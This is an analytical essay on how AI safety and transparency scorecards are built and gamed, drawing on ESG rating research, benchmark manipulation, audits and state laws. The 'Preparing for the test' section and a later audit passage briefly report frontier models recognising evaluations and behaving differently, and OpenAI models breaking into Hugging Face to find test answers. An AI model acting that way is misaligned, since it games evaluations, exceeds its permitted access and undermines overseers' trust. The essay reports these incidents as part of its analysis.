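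Readers also need to know who the scorers work for. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. The paper discloses this and states that the scores were final before he started and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

### Why ESG raters disagree

Investors have dealt with conflicting environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores for years. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, agree almost perfectly, with correlations close to 0.99. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.) Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki note in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) that correlations between ESG ratings are often below 0.60.

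*Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compares six raters and considers three possible sources of disagreement. Raters can differ in scope, for instance if only one looks at lobbying. They can differ in measurement, such as when one judges how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. They can also give the same category different weights.

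The three are hard to separate because raters use different indicators and don't fully reveal their formulas. Berg and his colleagues did it in four steps:

1. They sorted all 709 of the raters' indicators into 64 categories.
2. For each rater, they averaged a company's indicators within each category to get a category score.
3. They estimated each rater's weights by finding the combination of category scores that best reproduced its published ratings.
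4. They then took the raters in pairs and split up the differences between their ratings. Categories that only one of the two covered gave the effect of scope. For the shared categories, they applied one common set of weights to both raters, so any difference that remained had to come from measurement. The rest came from the raters' own weights.

Measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weights only 6%. A compiler would therefore probably do better to define each indicator precisely and test whether two people score it the same way than to spend months debating weights.

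The researchers also found a rater effect. A rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others too, as if an overall impression had influenced the individual judgements. This could easily happen with AI developers, because most experts already have an opinion of OpenAI or xAI before they see the evidence. Anthropic got the best score in every domain of the Winter 2025 index. It may have deserved that, but a rater effect would produce the same pattern. Scoring all the companies on one indicator before moving on to the next can partly reduce the effect, because the judge compares answers instead of concentrating on one company at a time.

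Changing the rater can also change what researchers conclude. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki studied 200 large European companies in carbon-intensive sectors, using data from 2023. They measured greenwashing as the gap between a company's climate disclosure score, from the non-profit CDP, and its performance on actual emissions. At first, companies in a flagship stock market index had much wider gaps, which suggested that attention from investors improves reporting more than conduct. When the researchers kept the same companies and emissions data but replaced the CDP score with an environmental score from the data company LSEG, the effect of index membership disappeared.

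Companies that used more renewable energy still had narrower gaps after the change. This finding is also easier to believe, because buying renewable energy costs more than endorsing a reporting framework. The study covers a single year, and the researchers considered 421 models before choosing one, so the exact sizes of the effects deserve some caution.

Comparing two scorecards can mislead when they cover different companies. In the transparency index, developers with open-weight flagship models average 50 points and the others 35, whereas in the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index the open developers score far lower than the others. This difference arises mostly because the AI Safety Index doesn't include IBM and AI21 Labs, the most transparent open developers. Among the seven companies in both indexes, the open developers score lower on transparency too, with 30 points against 34.

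### Comparing two AI scorecards

Both scorecards came out in December 2025. Their scores are on different scales, so the simplest way to check how far they agree is to compare how they rank those seven companies.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Rank | Transparency index | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
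| Google | 2.08 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 31 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 6 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 7 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 16. Spearman's correlation turns this sum into a number between −1, for opposite orders, and 1, for identical ones. If n is the number of companies and d is each difference in rank:

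Correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here that is 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (7 × 48), or 1 − 96 ÷ 336, which comes to about 0.71.

Seven companies are too few to establish how closely the two rankings agree, though this correlation seems fairly strong. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 9% of the time. A rough 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 0.95, and leaving out xAI alone would raise the correlation to 0.89. The bottom four companies in the AI Safety Index are within 0.19 points of each other, less than the step from a D to a D+, so their order could easily have been different.

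The correlation supports the modest conclusion that both scorecards put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of the rest. It can't show that either scorecard measures vigilance, because both rely on what companies publish and so would agree to some extent even if neither measured it.

The two rankings disagree most over xAI, which came fourth in the AI Safety Index and last in the transparency index. The transparency index's 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as training data, don't explain the disagreement. The AI Safety Index has no equivalent, but xAI would still have come last of the seven without them.

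Differences in measurement explain more of the disagreement between the two scorecards, which both judge openness but reached very different results. The AI Safety Index gave xAI a C for information sharing, level with Google DeepMind and above Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Half of the indicators in that domain record things a company has signed or submitted, and xAI had answered the institute's survey but didn't write a report for the transparency index. The scorecards also disagree about whether xAI discloses risk thresholds. Wan and colleagues list it among the companies that disclose none, while the Future of Life Institute credits it with quantitative ones. Timing may account for some of this, because the transparency researchers compiled their report on xAI in May and June 2025 and the institute collected evidence until November.

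The remaining difference comes from which domains are included. Without the information sharing domain, xAI would have fallen behind Meta but stayed ahead of DeepSeek and Alibaba, partly because it had published a safety framework and those two hadn't. The effect of weights can't be isolated because each reviewer chose their own.

The same comparison with the Summer 2026 grades gives 0.79 for eight companies, now including Mistral. DeepSeek now has the biggest mismatch, because xAI's grade has fallen. This suggests the earlier mismatch over xAI was not a very stable fact about the company.

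### The company's right to reply

Scorers make mistakes, and the company is often the first to notice. The first transparency index (covered in Fortune, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators and let them object before publication. Eight objected, asking for 8.75 more points on average and receiving 1.25, according to Rishi Bommasani and his colleagues, who ran the index.

That could mean the original scores were accurate or that the scorers were stubborn. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which, but they do show that the researchers didn't simply give in.

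In 2025, companies gained far more by replying. They clarified or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators on average, and nearly a quarter of the points in the final scores came from this stage. The 2023 and 2025 figures aren't really comparable, because the process had changed. In 2023 the researchers scored what was already public, so a company gained points mostly by showing that they had missed or misread something. By 2025 it could also earn points by disclosing new information, which is good for the public but favours companies with staff to spare for long email exchanges.

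Companies should have a right of reply, both to correct scorers' errors, such as a misread policy, and to disclose new information. The published record should show which of these led to a change, because the old score was wrong only in the first case. Private discussions also give companies a chance to pressure the scorers, a familiar worry with ESG ratings. A database can limit this by giving every company the same deadline and publishing each request with the decision and the reason for it.

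If a company persuades the scorers to read a rule differently, they should apply the new reading to every company. Otherwise the companies that argue most will be scored more generously. The transparency researchers applied new readings to every company in a small number of cases.

### One score or a profile?

The best argument for a single score is that people use it. When the Summer 2026 index came out, an AFP report in Digital Journal led with Anthropic's first place. A poor ranking can also embarrass a chief executive in front of the board, which a table of 37 indicators rarely does. If compilers don't publish a total, someone else will probably add up the columns with less understanding of what they mean.

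A profile, which shows each area separately, hides less than a single score. Averages let a strength in one area make up for a failure in another, which can be the wrong way to judge safety. Excellent privacy rules don't compensate for a developer having no plan to control its most powerful models. If the AI Safety Index capped each company's overall grade at its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. That rule is harsh and would give most companies the same grade, but it is no more arbitrary than an average.

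Zach Stein-Perlman kept AI Lab Watch's numbers despite his doubts because he thought they were much better than nothing. That is probably true for readers who would otherwise have had no idea which developers were more careful. The argument is weaker for readers who would have looked at the details if there had been no total score.

Reporters will use a profile if it is short enough. Fortune's (2025) story on the Winter 2025 edition focused on the letter grades, but it singled out the row for existential safety, where every company got a D or an F, as perhaps the most glaring result. Six graded rows seem manageable for a journalist on a deadline, and readers learned something from them that the overall grades would have hidden.

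A compiler could therefore put the profile first and replace the exact ranking with broad groups. On the Summer 2026 scores, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would form the top group, Meta would be some way behind, and the other five would be at the bottom. Readers would no longer see that Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, but that difference is too small to rely on.

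## How organisations raise a score without improving

Once customers, investors or job applicants use a scorecard, developers benefit from a higher score even if they only appear to take more care.

Investors sometimes reward a better score even when the company has not changed. *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* (Dumitrescu, 2025) reports that individual investors respond strongly when an ESG rating rises only because the rater changed its method, particularly if the company is well known. Institutional investors appear indifferent to such upgrades.

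### When rewards help and when they do harm

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers are paid according to their pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder on the basic skills in the test but spend less time on creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. If tasks compete for the same time, a strong reward for one draws effort away from the other. They showed that in some cases the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for results.

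Their model can also cover people who manipulate the measure itself, such as managers who massage their accounts. A small example with invented numbers applies the idea to an AI developer. The developer chooses an amount of real care, *a*, and an amount of cosmetic effort, *g*, which only improves appearances. Neither can be negative. The scorecard can't tell them apart, so the score is *a* + *g*. The developer picks the amounts that make this as large as possible:

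4a + b(a + g) − (2a² + 0.5g² + 1.5ag)

The first term is what care is worth to the developer without any scorecard, for instance because it prevents lawsuits. The second is the reward for the score, at *b* per point. The bracket contains the costs, and its 1.5ag term means that each kind of effort makes the other more expensive, as when the same few people run the safety tests and write the policies.

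The developer increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

- for care, 4 + b = 4a + 1.5g
- for cosmetic effort, b = g + 1.5a, if any is worth doing.

With no reward, cosmetic effort earns nothing, so g = 0 and a = 1. When the reward is small, g stays at 0 because the first bit of cosmetic effort costs more (1.5a) than it earns (b). The developer therefore sets a = 1 + b ÷ 4, and care increases with the reward until b reaches 2.4. Above that, the developer also puts in cosmetic effort, and solving the two equations together gives a = (4 − 0.5b) ÷ 1.75, so care falls as the reward rises.

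| Reward per point (b) | Real care (a) | Cosmetic effort (g) | Score (a + g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A modest reward raises the developer's care by 60%, and the increase in its score is fully earned. At a reward of 4.5, the developer takes no more care than it would without a scorecard, but its score is four times as high. At a reward of 6, it takes little more than half its original level of care, and its score is nearly six times as high.

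Care falls in this example because of four assumptions.

- The two kinds of effort compete. Without the 1.5ag term, care would rise with every increase in the reward. The score would still be inflated, but the scorecard would do no harm.
- Cosmetic effort gets full credit. If the scorecard gave it half credit, the developer wouldn't bother with it until the reward reached 12, and care would never fall.
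- Cosmetic effort is cheap. If it cost as much as care (2g² instead of 0.5g²), care would keep rising, only more slowly after 2.4.
- The developer values care to begin with. If it didn't (no 4a term), it would take no care at any reward and spend only on appearances, so there would be no care to lose.

The turning point of 2.4 applies only to this example. But the example does give compilers a reason to ask whether the people faking an indicator would otherwise be working on safety, as well as how easy the indicator is to fake. If they would be, and faking is easy, the indicator is a poor choice for an influential scorecard.

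An organisation has at least five ways to raise its score without improving: it can write a policy to fit a criterion, disclose selectively, narrow a definition, prepare for the test, or pressure the rater.

### Writing a policy to fit a criterion

The best evidence of how organisations raise a score without improving comes from ESG ratings. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) follows 300 companies that the rater Sustainalytics assessed every month from August 2009 to September 2019. Sustainalytics scored each company from 0 to 100 on dozens of criteria, then combined the scores using weights that it changed from time to time. A company that wanted a better rating therefore had most to gain by raising its scores on criteria whose weights had just increased.

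When Sustainalytics gave criteria more weight, companies' scores on them rose in the same month. Scores rose by roughly 0.9 points, or about 14% of a typical change, for each percentage point of extra weight. They did not fall correspondingly when Sustainalytics reduced a weight.

The average rise of 0.9 points probably came from large changes in a few companies' scores. The most common scores were 0 and 100, because many criteria only record whether a company has something, such as a policy. An average rise of one point could mean that one company in a hundred adopted a policy while the other 99 did nothing.

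General trends can't easily explain the result, because the researchers compared each score with the company's usual score on that criterion, its other scores that month, and other companies' scores on the same criterion. The effect was positive in ten of the eleven calendar years, but statistically significant in only five. It was strongest for environmental criteria and unreliable for governance.

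The effect was larger for Sustainalytics' criteria on preparedness (does the company have a human rights policy?) than for those on disclosure (does it report on its suppliers?) or performance (how many staff leave each year?). A company can write a simple policy on money laundering in a few days, but it can't do much about staff turnover in a month.

AI developers face deadlines that encourage the same response. The Seoul commitments gave companies until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. That month, xAI published a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six. Given the timing, xAI seems to have written the draft with the deadline in mind, but a company acting in good faith could also publish a thin first draft.

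### Did the companies really improve?

Cornaggia and Cornaggia tested several explanations for the same-month rise, starting with the possibility that companies had changed their conduct. They isolated the part of each score that the weights predicted. If that part reflected real improvement, companies with more of it should have had fewer scandals. They checked this against RepRisk, a database of news about harmful corporate conduct, and found no drop in incidents over the following year, even when they counted severe incidents more heavily.

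The study also checked the environmental scores against official US records of toxic chemicals. Again, it found almost no reductions for up to two years afterwards. The two exceptions were tiny reductions, of about 0.003 and 0.005 standard deviations, in chemicals that companies treated or transferred off-site.

Another possible explanation is that Sustainalytics changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the weight. Scores did become more volatile when weights rose, as this would predict. The researchers reply that a change of method gives no reason to expect scores to rise rather than fall, and the scores rose. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because a rater could make a criterion easier to meet while giving it more weight.

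Sustainalytics does not seem to have catered to the companies by favouring criteria on which they already did well. To do that, it would have dropped criteria with low scores and added ones with high scores. The criteria it dropped averaged 61.5 points in the month it dropped them, while the new ones averaged 47.6.

The remaining explanation is that companies were managing their ratings. Sustainalytics sent each company a draft report and asked for comments, so a company could point to a new policy just as that policy became valuable. The effect also tended to be larger at companies with more ESG-focused investors or more sales in Europe, and these companies presumably had more to gain from a good rating.

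This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody observed a company writing a policy to raise its rating. Some companies may have had the policy for years and submitted it only when it started to count. Their new scores would then be more accurate than the old ones, even though their conduct hadn't changed. News reports are also a crude measure of conduct, because a good policy might prevent a crime that the press would never have reported. The study therefore found no visible improvement alongside the higher scores, but conduct may still have improved.

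### Promises that don't materialise

Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms*, studied what companies do after earning a good rating. They sorted 169 measures, covering 7,232 companies between 2003 and 2020, into promised performance (reports, policies, activities and targets) and realised performance (controversies and measured results, such as pollution).

Ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE mainly followed companies' promises to improve, and were often higher where actual performance was worse. Companies had not delivered the promised improvements up to 15 years later. An investor who bought only the top-rated 10% of companies in each industry would have had a portfolio with 40% more emissions than the market and more than three times as many controversies.

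The researchers also estimated what a better rating is worth, using a 2014 EU directive that made companies report more without making them perform better. The directive applied in Germany and Austria but not in Switzerland. German and Austrian companies' cost of capital fell by about 0.9 percentage points compared with that of similar Swiss companies. This would save a company with €1 billion of capital about €9 million a year, far more than it costs to write a few policies.

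These findings depend on how the researchers sorted the measures. For example, they counted a waste reduction initiative as a promise because companies usually report only whether they have one, though some initiatives presumably do reduce waste. Company size may also distort the comparison, since large companies tend to publish more and journalists write more about them. The researchers adjusted for size but acknowledge that they couldn't remove the problem completely.

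A company can miss a target it meant to meet, so an unmet promise isn't proof of gaming. Vague promises make it harder to tell gaming from honest failure, because outsiders can't establish what the company intended to do.

### Disclosing selectively

CDP scores companies on their answers to a climate questionnaire and publishes its scoring method in detail. In *The Influence of Rating Methodology on Disclosure Behavior* (2026), Patrick Callery replicated that method to measure how much each part of a company's disclosure counted towards its score. Companies put more effort into the parts that counted more, and changed what they disclosed when CDP changed how much each part counted. On average, higher ratings did not go with better performance on carbon emissions.

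This is much the same pattern as at Sustainalytics, found with a different rater and method, which makes both results more believable. It also shows a drawback of publishing a database's scoring rules. Outsiders can check them, but developers can also see which points are easiest to gain.

A company can also disclose bad news in terms few people will understand. *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency* argues that companies may deliberately make environmental disclosures more complex to obscure their negative content. An index that scores only whether a company has disclosed something would still award the point.

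In AI, the best-documented case of selective disclosure concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper's corresponding authors work at Cohere, a competitor of these companies, but a count of private versions is easier to check than an opinion about them.

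Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model with the same true ability, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. If the company tested only one version and published whatever score it got, that score would on average be right.

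Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be genuine. Private testing also has an honest use. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the site's users enjoy trying models before anyone else, though the number of tests surprised him. A database that records leaderboard scores should at least record how many versions the company tested.

### Narrowing a definition

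A company can improve a figure by changing what the figure covers. Employers do this when they classify an injury as needing only first aid so that they don't have to record it.

Climate targets are easier to game because companies set the terms themselves. Callery's *Research focus*, an overview of his work, describes a study in which he and Eun-Hee Kim matched companies' carbon targets from one year to the next. Companies regularly changed the terms, and the adjusted targets became less aggressive over time. Companies' claims to have met their targets also frequently contradicted the researchers' calculations from the companies' own emissions figures.

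Even a tougher target can be misleading. Callery and Kim found that when companies strengthened a target, on average they also gave themselves more time to meet it, and their emissions then rose. A database that recorded only the headline percentage would show these companies becoming more ambitious.

An organisation can also raise its score by moving harm outside what the score measures. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a 2023 study by Duchin, Gao and Xu, who found that companies could look greener by selling polluting plants, although the sales didn't change pollution levels. An AI developer could similarly improve its figures on data workers' pay by moving the worst-paid work to a contractor that its reports don't cover.

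### Preparing for the test

Volkswagen is a clear case of a company preparing for a test. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of this in 2015, saying that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US. The test figures accurately measured the cars' emissions during the test but were no guide to their emissions on the road.

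Meta's results for Llama 4 are a milder case. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Anyone who assumed the results described one model would have expected more than any single version could deliver.

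Meta had already disclosed part of this when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. It said the version on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different. Meta denied a more serious accusation, that it had trained its models on test questions, and LeCun's quoted remarks don't contradict that denial.

Test questions can also get into training data by accident. Issues in Science and Technology points out that OpenAI disclosed this for several benchmarks in its technical report on GPT-4. Accidental contamination can inflate a score as much as cheating, but it is weaker evidence of dishonesty, especially when the developer reports it.

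Volkswagen's cars could recognise a test only because engineers arranged it, but frontier AI models can sometimes tell that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently as a result without anyone at the developer wanting this. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. A developer may therefore publish a misleading score in good faith. For judging a developer's vigilance, the useful fact to record is whether it checked for such behaviour before publishing the score.

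### Pressing the rater

Companies can also try to change the rater's mind. Cornaggia and Cornaggia quote Simon MacMahon, head of ESG research at Sustainalytics, as saying that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view" to his team. He added that new information doesn't always change a rating. But a rater may give way because it needs something from the company.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business, and governments cared a great deal about their positions. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, hired by the bank to investigate, reported that senior figures at the bank had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition. The bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time and wanted China's support. China ranked 78th, but would have ranked 85th without the changes staff made. The bank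 ended the index that September.

People still dispute who was responsible. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's former chief executive, rejected the findings about her. By then she was running the International Monetary Fund, whose board judged that the evidence didn't conclusively show she had acted improperly.

The pressure at the World Bank came from the rater's own managers. Anyone judging a scorecard's independence should therefore look at what else its publisher wants from the organisations it rates. For an AI scorecard, that might be funding, early access to models or answers to the next survey.

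A company may sometimes get a higher rating without asking for one. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that raters give higher ratings to companies with which they share a large institutional owner, especially when that owner holds a bigger stake in the rater.

Raters that sell to investors may also have their own reasons to distort ratings. *The ESG Rating Game* (Duan, Song and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how two agencies weigh the income from winning customers against the damage to their reputations from publishing untruthful ratings. In the model, the agencies can publish different ratings from the same information because one worries less about its reputation, and greenwashing by companies makes the distortion worse. The model shows that this could happen but does not show that any particular agency does it.

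### Evidence on the other side

Some studies find that disclosure and ratings are associated with better conduct. *Coming Clean* (2011) found that large US companies with better environmental performance voluntarily disclosed more about climate change. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects* found that companies often cut their emissions when raters covered more of their peers.

Results also differ between countries. In their master's thesis, *ESG Rating Divergence and their Predictive Power for Carbon Emissions*, Onuki and Dovidat (2025) note that Chinese studies generally find lower emissions at companies with higher ratings. Their own study of 478 large European companies found no such link, and higher Refinitiv scores were even associated with higher emissions the following year. The Chinese studies used Chinese ratings, so the difference could come from the raters, the companies or their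 reporting rules.

Bui, Chelli and Houqe (2021) found in *Climate change disclosure ratings* that companies with poor CDP ratings later raised their disclosure scores but did not improve their emissions performance. However, publishing emissions intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) had some effect.

These findings may be compatible if, as in the model, rewards work better when the measure is close to the thing that matters. Research on executive pay at large US companies, described in Callery's overview, offers some support. It found lower greenhouse gas emissions where bonuses depended explicitly on emissions, while bonuses tied to ESG in general were less effective. This doesn't prove that the bonuses lowered emissions, since a company that already plans to reduce its emissions has less reason to avoid such a bonus.

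Companies also differ in how hard they try to influence their ratings. *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence* (2026) sorted 13 listed German companies into four types, including "Passive Receivers". A good score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company has worked on the score.

### Separating proof from suspicion

The cases above rest on very different kinds of evidence, and a database should not treat them alike.

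| Case | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Software in the cars and a guilty plea | Little about whether it happened |
| Llama 4 benchmarks | Public admission by Meta's departing chief AI scientist | Who decided, and how much the scores rose |
| *Doing Business* | Outside investigation | Who was responsible |
| Private tests on Chatbot Arena | Number of versions tested | How much of the best score was luck |
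| Sustainalytics scores | Pattern across 300 companies | Whether any particular company gamed its rating |
| xAI's draft framework | Timing | Whether xAI wrote it mainly to meet the deadline |

A pattern across hundreds of companies can show that gaming is common without showing that any particular company did it. If one company in a hundred wrote a policy to raise its score, an accusation against a randomly chosen company would almost certainly be wrong.

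The word "gaming" also implies intent, so compilers should attribute it to named critics unless there is an admission, a court judgment or direct evidence of the method. For Chatbot Arena, they can simply state that Meta tested 27 private versions before release.

Developers may also be punished for meeting a scorecard's criteria. The AI Safety Index encourages developers to publish detailed safety frameworks, but a suspicious reader could dismiss Meta's more detailed framework as paperwork. Even a policy written to raise a score may restrict what a developer does later, because California can fine large developers that violate their own frameworks. Readers would learn more by checking whether Meta tests its newer models differently.

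### Warning signs in the data

Compilers can look for several patterns using only public information. None of these patterns proves gaming, and each has an innocent explanation that compilers should check before publishing a suspicion.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise when an item gains weight but don't fall when it loses weight | Sustainalytics | Companies send in documents they already had |
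| Policies improve but outcomes don't | Companies studied by Bams and van der Kroft | Outcomes take longer to change |
| Test results and everyday results drift apart | Volkswagen | Everyday use is harder than the test |
| Companies publish only some of their results | Chatbot Arena | The other versions were early experiments |
| Companies change the terms of a target before it falls due | Carbon targets | A merger or sale changed the business |
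| A score changes without any new public evidence | *Doing Business* | The scorer corrected a mistake |

Issues in Science and Technology adds two signs for AI benchmarks: scores that suddenly reach the maximum, and shrinking differences between the best models. Both can also mean that the models have become good at the task. To find out which explanation is right, a compiler needs to test the same ability with new questions of equal difficulty. If the models do much worse, they had probably learned the old test.

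A score that rises slowly and then suddenly speeds up, with no change in outcomes, deserves a closer look because it may be another sign of gaming. In the model of care and cosmetic effort, raising the reward by 1 adds 0.25 to the score below the turning point and about 1.14 above it, since the developer has by then switched to an easier way of earning points.

These checks are harder to apply to AI developers than to companies with ESG ratings because there are so few AI developers. Suppose a scorecard covering nine developers gives more weight to whistleblower policies, and the average score for those policies then rises by 11 points while other scores rise by 3. The extra 8 points would be striking across 300 companies, but among nine developers, a single one going from 0 to 100 would account for the whole 11-point rise. The compiler would learn more by reading that developer's new policy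 and finding out whether any of its staff have used it.

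## Checking reports and making measures harder to game

A compiler who wants to know whether staff have ever used a whistleblower policy usually has to ask the company and trust its answer. Much of the AI Safety Index depends on answers like this. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the high stakes.

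Compilers can still find some errors by comparing a company's statements with each other. The institute's survey asked developers whether they had released the same version of their flagship model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option that said it had changed the model afterwards but had described all the changes in its documentation. In the comment box, it wrote that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention them, though its fuller reports on earlier models give more detail. Anyone who read the whole answer could have noticed the discrepancy without access to Google. The sheet that went to the graders repeats the ticked option but leaves out the comment.

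### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for a claim can be ranked by what it rules out.

| Evidence | What it rules out | Where AI indicators stood in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | Very little | Mistral's whistleblower policy, which it says it has |
| Published document | That there is no policy at all | Safety frameworks at five of the nine developers |
| Document with data | Claims too vague to dispute | Tests for dangerous abilities at the same five, with much less detail from xAI |
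| Outside test | Invented or misread results, on whatever the outsiders tested | Testing before release at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta; public benchmarks |
| Audit with access | Hidden bad results and quiet departures from policy, if the auditor sees the right files | None of the nine |
| Statement under legal penalty | Nothing by itself, but lying becomes more expensive | Large developers' statements about catastrophic risk, under California law |

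A legal penalty deters false reporting only if someone could discover the lie, so it works best alongside the other kinds of evidence.

Compilers should rank each claim separately, because one document can contain several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 has many pages of test results, but its conclusion that the model can't yet automate AI research rests partly on the judgement of one company officer, who considered how staff use the model. Anthropic did not use its task-based tests to reach that conclusion. Outsiders can't check the officer's judgement, although they can dispute the published scores.

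An outside tester runs its own tests on the model, while an auditor checks whether the company ran its tests properly and reported all the results, including unfavourable ones. The index lists independent review of a developer's own safety evaluations as "Not Mentioned" for all nine developers. Anthropic's framework commits it to some outside review, so this may change. The nearest thing to an audit so far is probably METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI limited what they could examine.

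### Fines for false statements

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

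Illinois has a similar ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California separately lets safety staff sue over retaliation.

These bans have several weaknesses.

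- They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This protects honest mistakes, but it also gives a company an obvious defence.
- The fines are small. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while drafting the law, according to the California Assembly analysis.
- They cover only catastrophic risk. A false claim about user privacy or data workers' pay would have to break some other law.

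The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information. Such a fine is a far bigger threat to a large company, but it applies to information given to the regulator, which the public may never see.

California lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it has to publish, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A database can therefore record "redacted as a trade secret" instead of "unknown".

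Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also let developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to read files on site.

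These audits will mostly check whether a developer complied with its own framework and the law's publication rules. They don't have to assess the framework's quality, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The developer also chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor a presumable interest in being hired again the next year. Virginia has told officials to study a different system based on independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper (2026).

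### How independent is an outside evaluator?

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute started asking developers about three kinds of ties to their outside evaluators. Financial ties include payment and shareholdings. Governance ties give one organisation influence over how the other is run, for example through a shared board member. Material commercial dependency means the evaluator relies on the developer for a significant part of its business.

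OpenAI gave the most detailed answer. The table shows which of its evaluators it listed as free of each tie.

| Evaluator | No financial ties | No governance ties | No commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI (government) | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| UK AI Security Institute (government) | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| METR | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Apollo Research | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
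| SecureBio | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Irregular | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It also gives them free use of its models for testing, which it doesn't count as a financial incentive.

A paid evaluator can still be right, and banning payment would leave much of the work to governments and charities with limited staff. METR, for example, didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity. But an evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer, even when no payment depends on the result. Google DeepMind told the institute that it pays evaluators, checks their independence and keeps payment separate from their conclusions. It gave no details about individual evaluators, so readers have to trust its checks.

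Meta's survey answer shows why a database should name the evaluators. Asked about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, Meta included Scale AI. It had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, which Wan and colleagues call a major acquisition. Meta may simply have listed every outside firm that helped, but Scale AI doesn't meet the survey's definition of independence. The institute records Meta's ties to its evaluators as "not specified".

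An evaluator with no ties can also have too little freedom to be useful. Three other things are worth checking:

- **Publication.** Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release. METR has published under these terms and said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of the findings and has the final say on it.
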